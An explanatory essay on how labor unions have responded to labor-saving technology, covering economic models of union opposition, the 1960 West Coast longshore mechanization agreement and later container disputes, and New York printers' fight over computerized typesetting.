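# Unions and New Technology: The Historical Record on the Docks, in Printing and Elsewhere

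## How can a union affect a new machine, and when does it gain from opposing one?

A labor union bargains with employers on behalf of a group of workers, usually reaching a written contract that covers pay, hours and methods of work. A labor-saving machine upsets that agreement by letting the employer make the same product with fewer of the union's members. Unions have responded to such machines with strikes, restrictive rules, demands for payment and outright bans, but more often they have accepted them. Peitchinis's *The Attitude of Trade Unions Towards Technological Changes* reported from a survey that, contrary to public belief, unions generally did not oppose new technology. The best-documented fights were over containerization on the docks, where cranes and standard steel boxes replaced piece-by-piece loading, and over typesetting at newspapers, where photographic and computerized methods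 replaced type cast in molten lead.

### The means a union has

During a strike, the employer loses output every day the plant stands idle. That hurts most where nobody can make up the loss later, as with a daily newspaper or a ship waiting at its berth. In a slowdown, members stay at work but do less, which puts similar pressure on the employer and loses them less pay. Neither works for long once the employer can run the plant without them. When Mobil's refinery workers walked out in February 1988, the manager at Torrance, California, planned to run the plant around the clock with about 300 managers and non-union staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2,000 Mobil Refinery Workers Walk Out in Three-State Strike*. The pickets doubted that this was safe. A Reuters report carried by Allwork.Space, on a later standoff between BP and some 800 refinery workers, said that the union's claim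 that the company needs its labor weakens if supervisors, contractors and replacements keep a refinery going long enough. New machines can help an employer reach that point sooner, since it needs fewer substitutes to run them. According to Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, this happened to New York's newspaper printers in 1974, when the Daily News began setting its pages on new equipment with staff from outside their union.

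A union can also regulate the work around a machine instead of the machine itself. A work rule is a contract term or custom that governs how people do a job, for example by setting the size of a crew or the weight of a load. A rule that requires labor the employer does not need is a make-work rule, which critics call featherbedding. The employer pays the surplus workers while the rule holds, and if the required crew is large enough, the machine saves nothing. Kresge (2020), in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, found American contracts that set minimum crews on safety grounds and others that allowed new equipment only for overflow work. Narrow job classifications also kept more workers on the payroll and protected senior ones, according to *Technological Change and the Work Environment*, a chapter of a National Academies report. All such rules fail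 when the employer can move the work to a plant they do not cover or when a competitor without them takes the business.

Jurisdiction is a union's recognized right to have its own members do a given kind of work. A union that claims jurisdiction over a new machine accepts the machine but asks that its members run it. The Teamsters' 2018 contract with the delivery company UPS, one of Kresge's examples, gives members any new tasks that technology creates in their line of work, along with the training. The employer then has to pay union wages and follow union rules on equipment that cheaper labor might have run, and sometimes faces a dispute with a second union that wants the same work. The claim gains the union little if the machine leaves no work to do.

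A union can also accept the machine in exchange for benefits for its members. These may include severance pay, early retirement, retraining or an income guarantee, which is a promise to pay workers for a set number of hours even when there is less work. One early-retirement plan in Kresge's inventory paid workers aged 53 and over 80 to 85% of their salary until they turned 65. Or the employer may agree to attrition, shrinking the workforce through retirements and departures instead of layoffs, though Parker notes that this makes it very hard for the union to attract new members. In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960 ("the 1960 agreement"), the ILWU, the US West Coast dockworkers' union, gave up restrictive work rules in return for an employer-paid fund. An employer has no reason to pay more than the machine will save, and little reason to pay anything once the machine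 is running.

Unions bargain for advance notice because of that timing, though notice alone protects nobody's job. The hotel workers' union UNITE HERE took the 1960 agreement as its model and won 165 days' notice of new technology at Marriott, according to The Meeting Magazines. In New York, hotel employers could introduce new technology unilaterally until a new contract took effect on July 1, 2026. They must now give 120 days' notice and bargain first, according to the Hotel Trades Council's own summary, *Enhanced job security*.

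Legislation reaches employers with whom the union has no contract. During the 1950s and 1960s the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, shifted its emphasis from contract terms to national programs for retraining, unemployment insurance and public jobs. Parker points out that these programs would have lifted most of the burden from the individual firm. More recently, Tech Policy Press' *How major labor unions are positioning on AI* reported that the public employees' union AFSCME planned to lobby on artificial intelligence and that UNITE HERE had testified about it before the Senate. The weakness of this route is that the union has to win and keep a legislative majority.

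### When a machine costs jobs

Whether a union would gain from using any of these means depends partly on how the machine changes the total amount of work. Suppose a port handles 1,000 tons a day at one hour of labor per ton, and a machine cuts that to half an hour. Suppose also that labor is the only cost, the hourly wage doesn't change, and competition keeps the price of handling a ton equal to its cost. The price then halves. How much more cargo arrives depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which tonnage rises when the price falls by 1%.

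If each ton takes h hours of work at an hourly wage of w, the price per ton is wh. Tonnage is A(wh)^(−e), where A is a constant for the size of the market and e is the price elasticity of demand. Total hours are tonnage times h, or A·w^(−e)·h^(1−e), so halving h multiplies total hours by 2^(e−1).

| Elasticity e | Tons per day after the machine | Hours per day after the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 707 |
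| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

So the same machine cuts the amount of work by 29% in one market and doubles it in another. Work falls if the price elasticity of demand is below one and rises if it is above one.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Labor is rarely the only cost. If wages make up half the cost of a ton and the other half stays fixed, halving the labor lowers the price by only a quarter. With e at 2, tonnage then rises to about 1,778 and hours fall to 889, instead of doubling as in the simple version. The example also ignores the cost of the machine. An employer with few competitors may keep the saving instead of lowering the price. Layoffs can come at once while new cargo takes years to arrive. The formula also counts only total hours, and the extra work may go to another port or another union.

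In *Union Attitudes to Labor-saving Innovation*, Dowrick and Spencer (1994) removed several of these restrictions. Their firms have market power, may use inputs besides labor, and face unions that may bargain over the wage. The union first decides whether it wants the innovation, then the wage is settled, then the firms choose their output. The dividing line is still an elasticity of one, but it now applies to the elasticity of labor demand, η, the percentage by which employment falls when the wage rises by 1%. (In the port example η and e are the same number, because labor is the only cost.) If L is employment and θ the efficiency of each worker, a small improvement at a fixed wage changes employment by (L/θ)(η − 1), so employment falls when η is below one.

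A union that can raise wages may still gain from a new machine, depending on its preferences. Suppose a union maximizes rent, the total by which its members' pay exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. If it can set the wage, it never loses from a labor-saving innovation, because it would already have raised the wage to where labor demand is elastic. Under bargaining, in the simplified version of the model, only a union that cares more about jobs than a rent maximizer does will oppose the machine. A union's attitude depended on its fear of job losses, while its bargaining strength had no systematic effect. Dowrick and Spencer infer that insurance against unemployment should make unions more welcoming of new technology, which is some reason to expect income guarantees to win their consent.

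How widely a union organizes also matters. A union at a single firm can gain when that firm gets a machine and takes business from its rivals. A union covering the whole industry also counts the jobs lost at the rivals, so it has more reason to object. Dowrick and Spencer cite eight industry-level estimates of the elasticity of labor demand, six of them below 0.5. They also cite a research review that found most unions put more weight on employment than they would if they were maximizing rents.

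In a 1984 British survey of 775 plants, which they also cite, only 6% of union representatives strongly resisted technical change and 27% resisted slightly. The other two-thirds were in favor. That is less opposition than one might expect if both conditions are so common. The representatives may have been thinking about their own plant's competitive position, or expecting a raise, but the survey figures alone are not enough to tell. The theory also leaves out working conditions, the pace of work and control over the job, and it considers small improvements, whereas containers were a large one.

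*Globalisation and union opposition to technological change* (Lommerud, Meland and Straume, 2006) models the same mechanism with two firms in two countries that sell in each other's markets. The union's satisfaction is (w − w₀)^θ × n, where w₀ is the wage available elsewhere, n is employment and θ (here a preference, not efficiency) is the weight on wages relative to jobs. The union is better off without the machine when θ is below a critical value, which is always less than one. Surprisingly, freer trade raises this critical value, so more unions oppose the machine, provided the home market is not too large relative to the foreign one. When trade becomes cheaper, the firm gains more sales abroad than it loses at home, so it employs more people. A given raise then eliminates the same number of jobs out of a larger total, which makes labor demand less elastic.

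In their account, seniority has the opposite effect. If secure "insiders" run the union and the job losses fall on the workers hired last, who have weaker claims to their jobs, the union puts more weight on wages and accepts the machine more readily.

Lommerud and colleagues ask what a union would choose if it had a veto, but they do not claim that unions usually have one. They also concede that the model fits the original Luddites badly. Those English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, when demand for labor was very low, and a revolt needs only some of the workers, perhaps those who have already lost their jobs.

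### Rotterdam and Las Vegas

Parker starts from two unions that faced automation within a few years of each other and responded quite differently. In December 2015 Rotterdam's container dockworkers voted overwhelmingly against the employers' offer. *As Robots Muscle In, Rotterdam's Dockworkers Vote to Strike* (Morris, 2015) reported a union estimate that automation would eliminate nearly 20% of jobs. The dockworkers struck for 24 hours on January 7. The unions wanted a promise of no compulsory redundancies, according to *Rotterdam port workers strike over job losses* (DutchNews, 2016), which mentioned overcapacity in the port as well as automation.

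In Las Vegas in 2018, Culinary Workers Union Local 226 had its members' authorization to strike but did not strike over automation. It settled for contracts that required notice, negotiation, free training and a payment to anyone laid off because of technology, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Pandemic accelerates adoption of self-service tech in resorts*. The 2023 contract round went further. Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) reported six months' notice of AI or robots at Caesars, plus retraining, severance and continued benefits. The union's secretary-treasurer has since said that it invokes its technology clauses "multiple times every month", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*. That statement does not show how often the clauses changed what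 an employer did.

Parker argues that a union's response depends on the range of occupations it represents. A craft union organizes one occupation, so a machine aimed at that occupation threatens nearly every member and gives the leaders strong reason to fight it. An industrial union covers many occupations, so most of its members keep their jobs and may share in the gains. A leader who fights the machine and loses is left with the members who never wanted the fight. Parker tests this explanation on American unions between 1948 and 1974, comparing the AFL-CIO and its industrial unions, which cautiously welcomed automation, with New York's newspaper printers, who resisted it.

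Dowrick and Spencer expect industry-wide unions to be more hostile, but their argument concerns how many firms a union spans, while Parker's concerns how many occupations. Both expect craft unions to resist. The evidence for Parker's argument is only suggestive. Parker acknowledges that craft unions also tend to be smaller and more skilled, which could also explain their resistance, and the archives do not directly show members of industrial unions pressing their leaders to accept new technology. The 1960 agreement also fits the theory poorly, because West Coast dockworkers sold their work rules even though they were hardly a more varied group than Rotterdam's. Parker does allow that a union may give way when it expects to lose or fears for its employer's survival.

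### What counts as success

Whether the Rotterdam dockworkers won depends on what counts as winning. They did not stop automation, since the July 2016 settlement let it go ahead. They may have delayed it, but showing this requires knowing when the terminals would have automated anyway, and the best guide is usually a similar employer without the union. A union can also change how a technology is used, by securing a larger crew than the employer wanted or putting a union member at the controls. Or the employer can introduce the technology just as planned, with compensation for the workers. Rotterdam looks closest to this last case.

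The gains also went to particular people. According to ETF's *Agreement on job security reached at Port of Rotterdam*, a statement from the European transport workers' federation, the deal guaranteed jobs until June 2020 to dockworkers who held permanent contracts on January 1, 2015. It also gave older workers shorter hours before retirement and included measures to prevent dismissals at a labor pool of 121 dockers. The guarantee did not cover anyone hired after the January date. Later entrants are the easiest group to overlook, because attrition can eliminate a job without anyone being laid off. Consumers gain from a machine if competition passes the saving on to them, and they wait longer for that gain if a union delays the machine.

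## What did dockworkers gain and lose when containers arrived?

### The docks before containers

Until the late 1950s, dockworkers moved most cargo piece by piece. Slings carried sacks, crates and barrels from the pier to the hold, where men stowed each piece by hand so it would not shift at sea. Many pieces were too heavy for one man, so dockworkers worked in pairs that could last for years (Weir 2012, *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen*). A ship might need 75 or 90 men before containers and about ten afterward, the historian Robert Cherny told Michigan Public (2022).

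On the West Coast the ILWU had controlled much of this work since the 1930s. Members elected the dispatchers, who sent men out from a hiring hall and spread the jobs evenly, so employers could not keep favorites. No sling could carry more than 2,100 pounds, which made the work safer but slower. Two other rules were plainly make-work. When cargo arrived on a pallet, someone had to set it down on the pier and longshoremen had to stack it on another pallet before it went aboard. Each hatch also had eight men in the hold, and by custom four worked while four rested, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1966).

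### Why Harry Bridges sold the rules

Harry Bridges, the Australian-born Marxist who had led the ILWU since its founding, fought mechanization on the docks for years before changing course around 1957. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, says he did so because trucks and railroads were taking coastal cargo from the ships and because the union feared that the government would impose worse terms. Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, adds that the union was politically isolated and that its members wanted pensions and health benefits. The federal government had tried repeatedly to deport Bridges. According to Air Freight News (2023), in *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path...*, Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director at the time, thought that Bridges wanted above all to preserve a strong union.

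The members' age also mattered. Boyden points out in *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* that the union had closed its register of longshoremen in 1948, and that by the late 1950s many members were close to retirement. A large payment when they left appealed to them more than a rule about pallets.

Weir thought the union sold its work rules too early, because piece-by-piece cargo still provided most of the jobs until 1969. But the rules were worth something to employers in 1960 for the same reason. An employer who had stopped using slings would have had no reason to pay for the removal of a limit on sling loads.

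### The terms

The Pacific Maritime Association bargains for the West Coast's shipping employers. Its *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let them change their methods, bring in labor-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need. It ended double handling and cut the minimum crew in the hold from eight to four, although employers had to add two men for unloading by hand and four for loading by hand. The 2,100-pound load limit survived only where the work had not changed since the union negotiated the limit. Adding men or a forklift counted as a change, and the employer could then set any load that was safe and practical. Weir's claim that the union did not keep even the load limit is wrong according to the agreement's text but nearly right in practice.

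The union could still object to speed-up, which the memorandum defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker. Extra output from machines, better organization or the end of a work rule did not count as speed-up. An objection would not normally stop the job. If the two sides disagreed about the crew size for a new method, the employer's number applied until the grievance procedure settled the matter. Men could stop work only over a real danger, and the union promised that "health and safety will not be used as a gimmick."

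In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million from a 1959 interim deal, the total was $29 million. According to Keesling's breakdown, about $3 million of each year's payment was for retirement, death and similar benefits, and $2 million was for an income guarantee. A man with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 when he retired.

The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and it applied only when the new methods cut their hours below the agreed 35 a week. Hours lost to a fall in trade did not count. If the money ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. The employers could also withhold up to $13,650 for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement, and they did not have to pay it later. That was roughly one day's share of their annual payment. Members ratified the deal by about two to one.

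### Hours, costs and earnings

The PMA's figures, which Keesling reprints, show two very different periods. The tonnage counts dry bulk cargo at a fifth of its weight, and the costs are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Tons (millions) | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour | Labor cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.02 |
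| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $3.31 |

Under the first agreement, output per hour rose by 40%, but tonnage rose by 57%, partly because of shipments for the Vietnam War, so there was more work in 1966 than in 1960. Labor cost per ton barely changed because the cost of an hour's labor also rose by more than 40%. Employers still did better than they would have under the old rules, and they saved on ships' time in port. Keesling cites an estimate that their net gain by 1966 was $120 million, about four times the fund.

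Containers had little to do with these early gains. In his 1969 study of the agreement, as Keesling reports it, Paul Hartman estimated that productivity had risen about 20% from its 1960 level by 1963 and 32% by 1964. The PMA's series gives 15% and 24%. Hartman attributed most of the rise to the end of the restrictive rules. By Fairley's figures, container tonnage on the coast was only 494,000 in 1960 but reached 8.7 million in 1970. Over the four years after 1966, output per hour rose by another 71%, far faster than tonnage, so the amount of work fell by a quarter.

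Some of the early productivity gains came from heavier loads, which longshoremen called "Bridges loads," without any machines to lift them. In the first year of the contract the accident rate rose by 20%, according to a union bulletin cited in *B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967), while the East Coast's fell slightly. The union had sold its restrictions on machines, and by 1963 Bridges was demanding that employers mechanize faster. They were reluctant to spend the money, the union filed grievances, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered employers to supply more forklifts and winches, as the historian Marc Levinson recounts in *The Box*.

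The income guarantee appears never to have paid out. Average hours stayed above 35 a week throughout, and by June 1966 that part of the fund held $13 million, about what the employers had put in. The union divided the money among the men who had been fully registered in 1960 and were still working, giving each $1,223.

### The 1966 renewal

The second agreement ran for five years and dropped the guarantee shortly before workers would have benefited from it. The employers now paid $6.9 million a year, and the main incentives were for retiring. The retirement payment rose to $13,000 and the monthly pension from $165 to $235. A man who stayed on after qualifying for the full payment lost $83.33 of it for every extra month, up to $3,000. Men who kept working got a raise of 90 cents an hour, the largest in the industry's history.

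According to Weir, the renewal also let employers hire skilled men for steady work, outside the hiring hall's rotation. *The 71' ILWU Strike Vote!* (Imbagliazzo 2001), a Los Angeles longshoreman's memoir, dates this clause (number 9.43) to 1960, but the 1960 memorandum contains no such clause. Officials assured members that the clause would involve a handful of men in each port. When container cranes arrived, employers used it to hire large numbers of men.

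This time 42% of voters opposed the contract. It lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle, but Weir notes that it carried San Francisco, where retired members could vote.

### Who paid for it

Fairley wrote in his 1979 book on the agreement that "though membership has declined, no one has been laid off, earnings have risen." The numbers broadly support him. The number of registered longshoremen on the West Coast fell 10%, from 16,002 in 1960 to 14,381 in 1970, through deaths and retirements. Average annual earnings of fully registered men rose from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977. Consumer prices rose by about 56% over those years, so real earnings grew by roughly a fifth, though from a low starting point. Fairley had taken part in the negotiations, but even Weir, the agreement's most persistent critic, concedes that automation put no registered West Coast longshoreman out of the industry.

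Weir's complaint was about the treatment of men who were not full members. Casuals, who were hired by the day without benefits, lost their work first. They had done as much as 10% of San Francisco's longshore work in some years of the 1950s. The union and the employers also began recruiting a class of regular longshoremen called "B men" in 1959. The B men paid dues but could not vote, and they took the jobs that full members (the "A men") had passed over, mostly deep in the hold. Their labor helped to generate the savings, but they had no share in the fund. In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 B men from the San Francisco docks after secret proceedings. By Weir's count, more than 80% of them were Black. Weir himself was among those expelled, which explains some of the anger in his writing. Their legal battle lasted seventeen years, according to the historian Lim.

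Steady hiring divided the full members as well. Crane operators worked long hours for high pay, while men in the big ports who relied on the hiring hall might get three days a week. Fairley and Weir can both be right, because Fairley was looking at jobs and Weir was also looking at workers' control over them. Before 1960 a longshoreman could refuse a load, change partners, or work two days a week and write books the rest of the week, as the philosopher Eric Hoffer did. Hoffer opposed the sale, saying his generation had no right to give away conditions it had inherited.

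### The 1971-72 strike

By 1971 hours were falling fast and the men had no pay guarantee. They voted to strike by 9,317 to 343. Their main demands were 40 hours' pay a week for A men, a smaller guarantee for B men, and jurisdiction over packing and unpacking containers. Employers were moving that work to inland depots staffed by Teamsters.

The strike closed the coast on July 1. After about 100 days, President Nixon obtained an injunction under the Taft-Hartley Act, which allows a federal court to suspend a strike for 80 days in a national emergency. Before the injunction expired, the men rejected the employers' last offer by 10,072 votes to 746, and in January they walked out again. They returned to work in late February 1972, after a total of 134 days on strike. Boyden blames Bridges for two weaknesses in the strike: members kept loading military cargo, which earned money for the large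 shipping lines, and the union's Canadian members handled American freight diverted through British Columbia.

Readers can use the employers' own record, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Strike of 1971* (1972), to compare the settlement with what had been proposed beforehand.

| | Employers' offer, June 28, 1971 | Settlement, February 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| First-year raise per hour | 50 cents | 72 cents, later cut to 42 |
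| Weekly guarantee, A men | 35 hours | 36 hours |
| Weekly guarantee, B men | none listed | 18 hours |

The Pay Board, a federal body that enforced Nixon's wage controls, made the cut, which left the first-year raise below the offer the men had struck over. They did not recover the missing 30 cents until 1974. The two sides had already agreed on the 72 cents and the hours in the guarantee by the time of the injunction, so the second walkout was largely about the guarantee's cost and about containers.

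The union won a tax of $1 a ton on container cargo that anyone outside the union packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. According to a later edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology*, a federal judge ruled the tax illegal in May 1972, after freight companies that used Teamsters complained. In June another ruling struck down the older clause that the union had fallen back on. Imbagliazzo's memoir lists container jurisdiction among the victories but mentions neither decision.

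The guarantee lasted, but the employers' liability was limited, at first to $5.2 million a year. Under the 1975 contract they paid out no more than 1/52 of the annual sum in any week, and Weir reports checks as low as 58% of the promised amount. A clause in the 1973 contract was perhaps more valuable. It barred any cut in the registered workforce except by attrition, unless both sides agreed.

### What the East Coast union got

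The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a separate union on the East and Gulf coasts, refused for years to discuss smaller crews. New York's standard gang had 20 men, and when employers tried to cut it in 1962, the dispute closed every port from Maine to Texas. David Stowe, who directed the federal study that followed, found that gang size was only part of the problem. Typically, two men in a gang were idle where employers could move dockmen into the hold, and six where local rules prevented it. Stowe's *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement* describes the 1964 New York settlement as a trade much like Bridges's. The union gave up three men per gang over four years and got 1,600 hours' pay a year for the regular workforce.

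The ILA's guarantee was better than the West Coast's. By 1969, according to Imbagliazzo, it had reached 2,080 hours, a full year's work, when the ILWU had none. Boyden claims that 18 ILA men were doing the work of 12 ILWU men. The payments continued for decades, and Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, found that a container tax was still financing them in 2005.

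This did not save the jobs, and most ILA members outside New York got much less. Philadelphia won a lower guarantee. In Charleston, Mobile and two other southern ports, more than three-quarters of the workforce was casual. The number of longshoremen in New York probably fell from 27,998 in 1960 to 18,197 in 1970, a far steeper drop than the ILWU's. Air Freight News, drawing on Fairley, gives those figures for the whole East and Gulf Coasts, but Stowe counted 27,134 dockworkers in New York alone in 1961-62. New York had also lost nearly half its dockworkers over the previous decade, largely because a new licensing agency was removing casuals from the register, so containers may not have caused all of the later decline.

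### Did the 1960 agreement make the West Coast ports grow?

Levinson writes that the agreement turned Los Angeles and Long Beach into the country's largest container ports. Air Freight News makes a similar claim about the whole coast but also credits the growth of trade with Asia. Fairley makes the more modest claim that without the change in rules, the new technology would have come more slowly and with more strikes.

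It is easier to defend the modest version, that the agreement removed an obstacle but growth on that scale needed the Asian cargo. San Francisco had the same union and the same contract as Oakland, yet its port declined while Oakland's grew rapidly. Carlsson, who blames the agreement for killing San Francisco's port, also says Oakland had heavy investment in cranes, space to store containers, and direct road and rail connections, which San Francisco lacked. New York, with its larger gangs and costly guarantee, remained the country's busiest container port into the 1980s. By the 1970s, Japanese shippers were landing Europe-bound containers at Oakland and sending them across the country by rail to save time, a route that depended more on geography than on work rules.

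### Port automation today

The disputes since then have mostly been about who does the work that remains. In 2012 a few hundred office clerks shut down much of the Los Angeles and Long Beach port complex because computers had allowed their jobs to be done elsewhere, and thousands of dockworkers honored their picket lines. The ILWU has allowed employers to automate terminals since its 2008 contract but has fought individual projects. During a 2019 dispute over automated equipment at Pier 400 in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) cited the 1960 agreement in a letter as proof that modernization was a tradition on the coast.

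The ILA has resisted automation more firmly. Its members struck from October 1 to 3, 2024, and returned to work after employers offered raises of 62% over six years. The two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025. Their contract, which runs to September 30, 2030, keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, including cranes, but must accept staffing guarantees with it.

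How much union resistance to automation costs employers depends on how well automation works, and so far the evidence that it does is weak. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023) found little sign anywhere in the world that large-scale automated terminals had earned back their investment. Terminal operators interviewed for the report shared the unions' doubts about the promised efficiencies. Containers, by contrast, cut the labor needed for a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, and a saving that large is much harder for a union to resist.

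## Did printers' resistance to computerized typesetting work?

New York's newspaper printers held off computerized typesetting for several years, perhaps a decade, and then accepted it in return for lifetime jobs. London's printers held out longer, and in 1986 one employer dismissed thousands of them and their colleagues all at once.

### Hot metal and cold type

From the late 1880s, newspapers set their text on the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast each typed line as a solid strip of metal. Other printers assembled the strips into pages. The work took years to learn, so a publisher could not easily replace printers who went on strike.

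The International Typographical Union (ITU) represented these printers across the United States. Its New York local, No. 6 ("Big Six"), had unusual control over the composing rooms where its members worked. The foremen belonged to the union, and a member with a steady job could hire a substitute whenever he liked, according to *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021).

Cold type took this work away in stages. The Teletypesetter ran the Linotype from punched paper tape, which could come from a wire service, so nobody at the newspaper had to type the stock tables. Computers then took over spacing the lines and hyphenating words, which had been a large part of the operator's skill. Photocomposition replaced the metal with film. Finally, reporters and editors began typing their stories into computers, and their own keystrokes produced the type.

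Publishers had long wanted a technology like computerized typesetting. In the 1940s their national association voted to spend $280,000 on research into new printing processes, and TIME's *The Press* speculated about a newspaper "printed" without printers.

### Setting type to throw it away

The ITU's best-known make-work rule concerned advertisements. Advertisers often had an outside shop set an advertisement and sent the newspaper a mold or plate. The newspaper printed from that, but its own printers later set the same advertisement again, and the unused type went into the "hell box" for melting. Printers called this "reproduction" and everyone else called it "bogus." It cost New York's publishers $1.2 million a year, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012).

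Elsewhere the practice was dying out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971) describes a 1960 survey in which 65% of the ITU locals that replied said they had abandoned it, and a later survey that found only 2 to 5% still did it. Some locals had informally traded the rule for coffee breaks or sick leave, much as West Coast dockworkers sold their work rules, and the national union formally allowed such trades in 1969. In New York, Big Six refused to discuss it.

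### The 114-day strike

Bertram Powers, a former Linotype operator, became president of Big Six in 1961. He allied the city's ten newspaper unions and prepared for a long strike, because he thought earlier strikes had failed for lack of preparation.

Accounts of his demands differ. Vanity Fair says he wanted a raise of $98 a week, two-thirds of a printer's pay. A chronology in the New York Daily News suggests that $98 was the publishers' estimate of what all 48 of the union's proposed contract changes would cost. By late February 1963, according to TIME's *Labor* (1963), he was asking for a $19 raise on a weekly wage of $145, plus a 35-hour week and other benefits that brought the total to about $37. He also wanted jurisdiction over any automated typesetting machines and a contract that expired on the same day as that of the Newspaper Guild, the union of reporters and office staff, which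 bargained first and so set the pattern for everyone else. The publishers wanted to use wire-service tape for stock tables.

On December 8, 1962, Big Six struck the four papers Powers considered financially sound. The publishers of the other major dailies locked out their workers within hours. About 20,000 people lost work, only 3,000 of them Powers' members. The printers could hold out because ITU members around the country voted to give 3% of their earnings to the strike fund.

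The settlement gave the printers the common expiration date, a shorter week and, by Vanity Fair's account, a weekly raise of $12.63. It let the publishers use Teletypesetter tape but required them to share the savings with the unions. The strike was a poor way to raise pay. The publishers had offered a weekly raise of $9.20 before it began, and a printer earning $145 a week lost about $2,360 in wages over the 114 days. The extra $3.43 a week would have taken some 13 years to make up that loss, leaving aside strike benefits and the shorter week.

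Four of the city's dailies had closed by 1967. The Daily Mirror closed first, on October 15, 1963, according to 6sqft's *How two 1960s strikes shaped NYC's newspaper culture forever*. The Herald Tribune, the Journal-American and the World-Telegram & Sun merged in 1966, and the combined paper lasted until May 1967. Vanity Fair says the strike helped close all four. Its strongest evidence is for the Herald Tribune, which resumed publication with 92,000 fewer daily readers and a payroll $1.26 million higher.

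But the Mirror was losing money before the strike. Television was already taking advertising from newspapers, and New York had gone from 19 dailies in the 1920s to seven before Powers called the strike. The papers that closed were also not all the weakest ones. TIME had named the Mirror and the Post as the shaky papers, yet the Post survived, perhaps because its publisher, Dorothy Schiff, broke with the other publishers and reopened four weeks early. Two papers that Powers had thought sound enough to strike did not survive. The strike most likely hastened closures that were coming anyway for at least some of these papers, but nobody can say by how many years.

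### A veto, and a price for using the machine

In the spring of 1965, in the next contract after the 1962-1963 strike, the publishers gave Big Six a veto over installing any new automation equipment, TIME's *Newspapers* reported, and the Times promised that its printers would lose jobs only through attrition. The city's leading labor mediator, Theodore Kheel, called the veto "a confession of failure" by the publishers, according to TIME. The journalist Scott Sherman overlooked this contract when he told WNYC Studios' *Great Newspaper Strike 1962-1963* that the printers "won the strike, but they lost the war" because the publishers had gained the right to bring in computerized typesetting.

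Powers was willing to let machines in for a price. When Schiff tried to install a typesetting computer at the Post that summer, the union asked for half the savings in wages. She refused to pay anything while the paper was in financial trouble, and she gave up the computer, according to TIME's *Unions*. The printers therefore got nothing. Under the union's terms, the publisher also had to pay for the computer out of her half of the savings, so a machine that cost more than half of what it saved in wages was not worth installing.

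### How the Daily News printed without its printers

In September 1973 Powers disguised himself as an apprentice and went to a trade show to see the latest photocomposing equipment. A salesman who didn't know who he was told him the equipment would make union printers irrelevant.

The following May the Daily News used such equipment to publish without them. People outside the union typed the text on special typewriters that punched it into paper tape, and the photocomposing machines turned the tape into film negatives of whole pages. The paper could print two million copies a day this way. TIME's *The Press* reported that when the first plate made with the new type reached the composing room, Powers crumpled it in front of everyone and police arrested him. Vanity Fair says that Big Six struck the News, but a caption in the Tamiment Library's *New York Daily News Printers Locked Out, 42nd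 Street and 3rd Avenue* (1974) says that the paper locked the printers out. The photographs come from the Communist Daily World, which was likely to take the union's side.

The printers had lost their main source of leverage, because a strike no longer stopped the paper, but in July they got the best terms they had ever had. Members approved an eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to TIME's *The Press*, and it let the Times and the Daily News automate completely. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* reports that in return the publishers guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times. The guarantees were for life, and one printer they covered was still on the Times payroll in 2012.

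The Times last used hot metal type in its edition of July 2, 1978, and switched to photocomposition the next day. It had promised jobs to about five people for each of the 160 Linotypes it scrapped.

### How long was the delay, and who gained?

The Times first aimed to computerize its typesetting in 1964, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019). It finished fourteen years later, four years after the union agreed. If the newspaper would have needed four years whenever it started, the union's resistance delayed computerization by about ten years.

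Even that may be too high, because the equipment of 1964 could do much less than that of 1974, and the Times might have chosen to wait. In the 1970s TIME's *The Press* still described newsrooms with computers as a small but growing number. But the Los Angeles Times, which kept unions out, quickly installed typesetting computers, and many other American papers switched to cold type in the 1960s. It seems safe to assume a delay of several years.

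The printers who already had jobs gained most, because they kept their wages through the delay and then could not be laid off. Publishers went on paying for labor they could have done without. Younger people who would otherwise have entered the trade also lost out, because Big Six could no longer bring new printers into the composing rooms. Protecting existing members in this way sacrificed the union's own future, as Powers presumably knew.

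### Would a more united labor movement have done better?

Michael Wallace argued in the July 1985 Monthly Labor Review that American newspaper unions had handled the new technology badly because they were divided by craft. He thought they had merged too late, after publishers had settled, plant by plant, who would run the machines. He contrasted them with unions in Britain and West Germany, which had cooperated earlier and kept control of the work.

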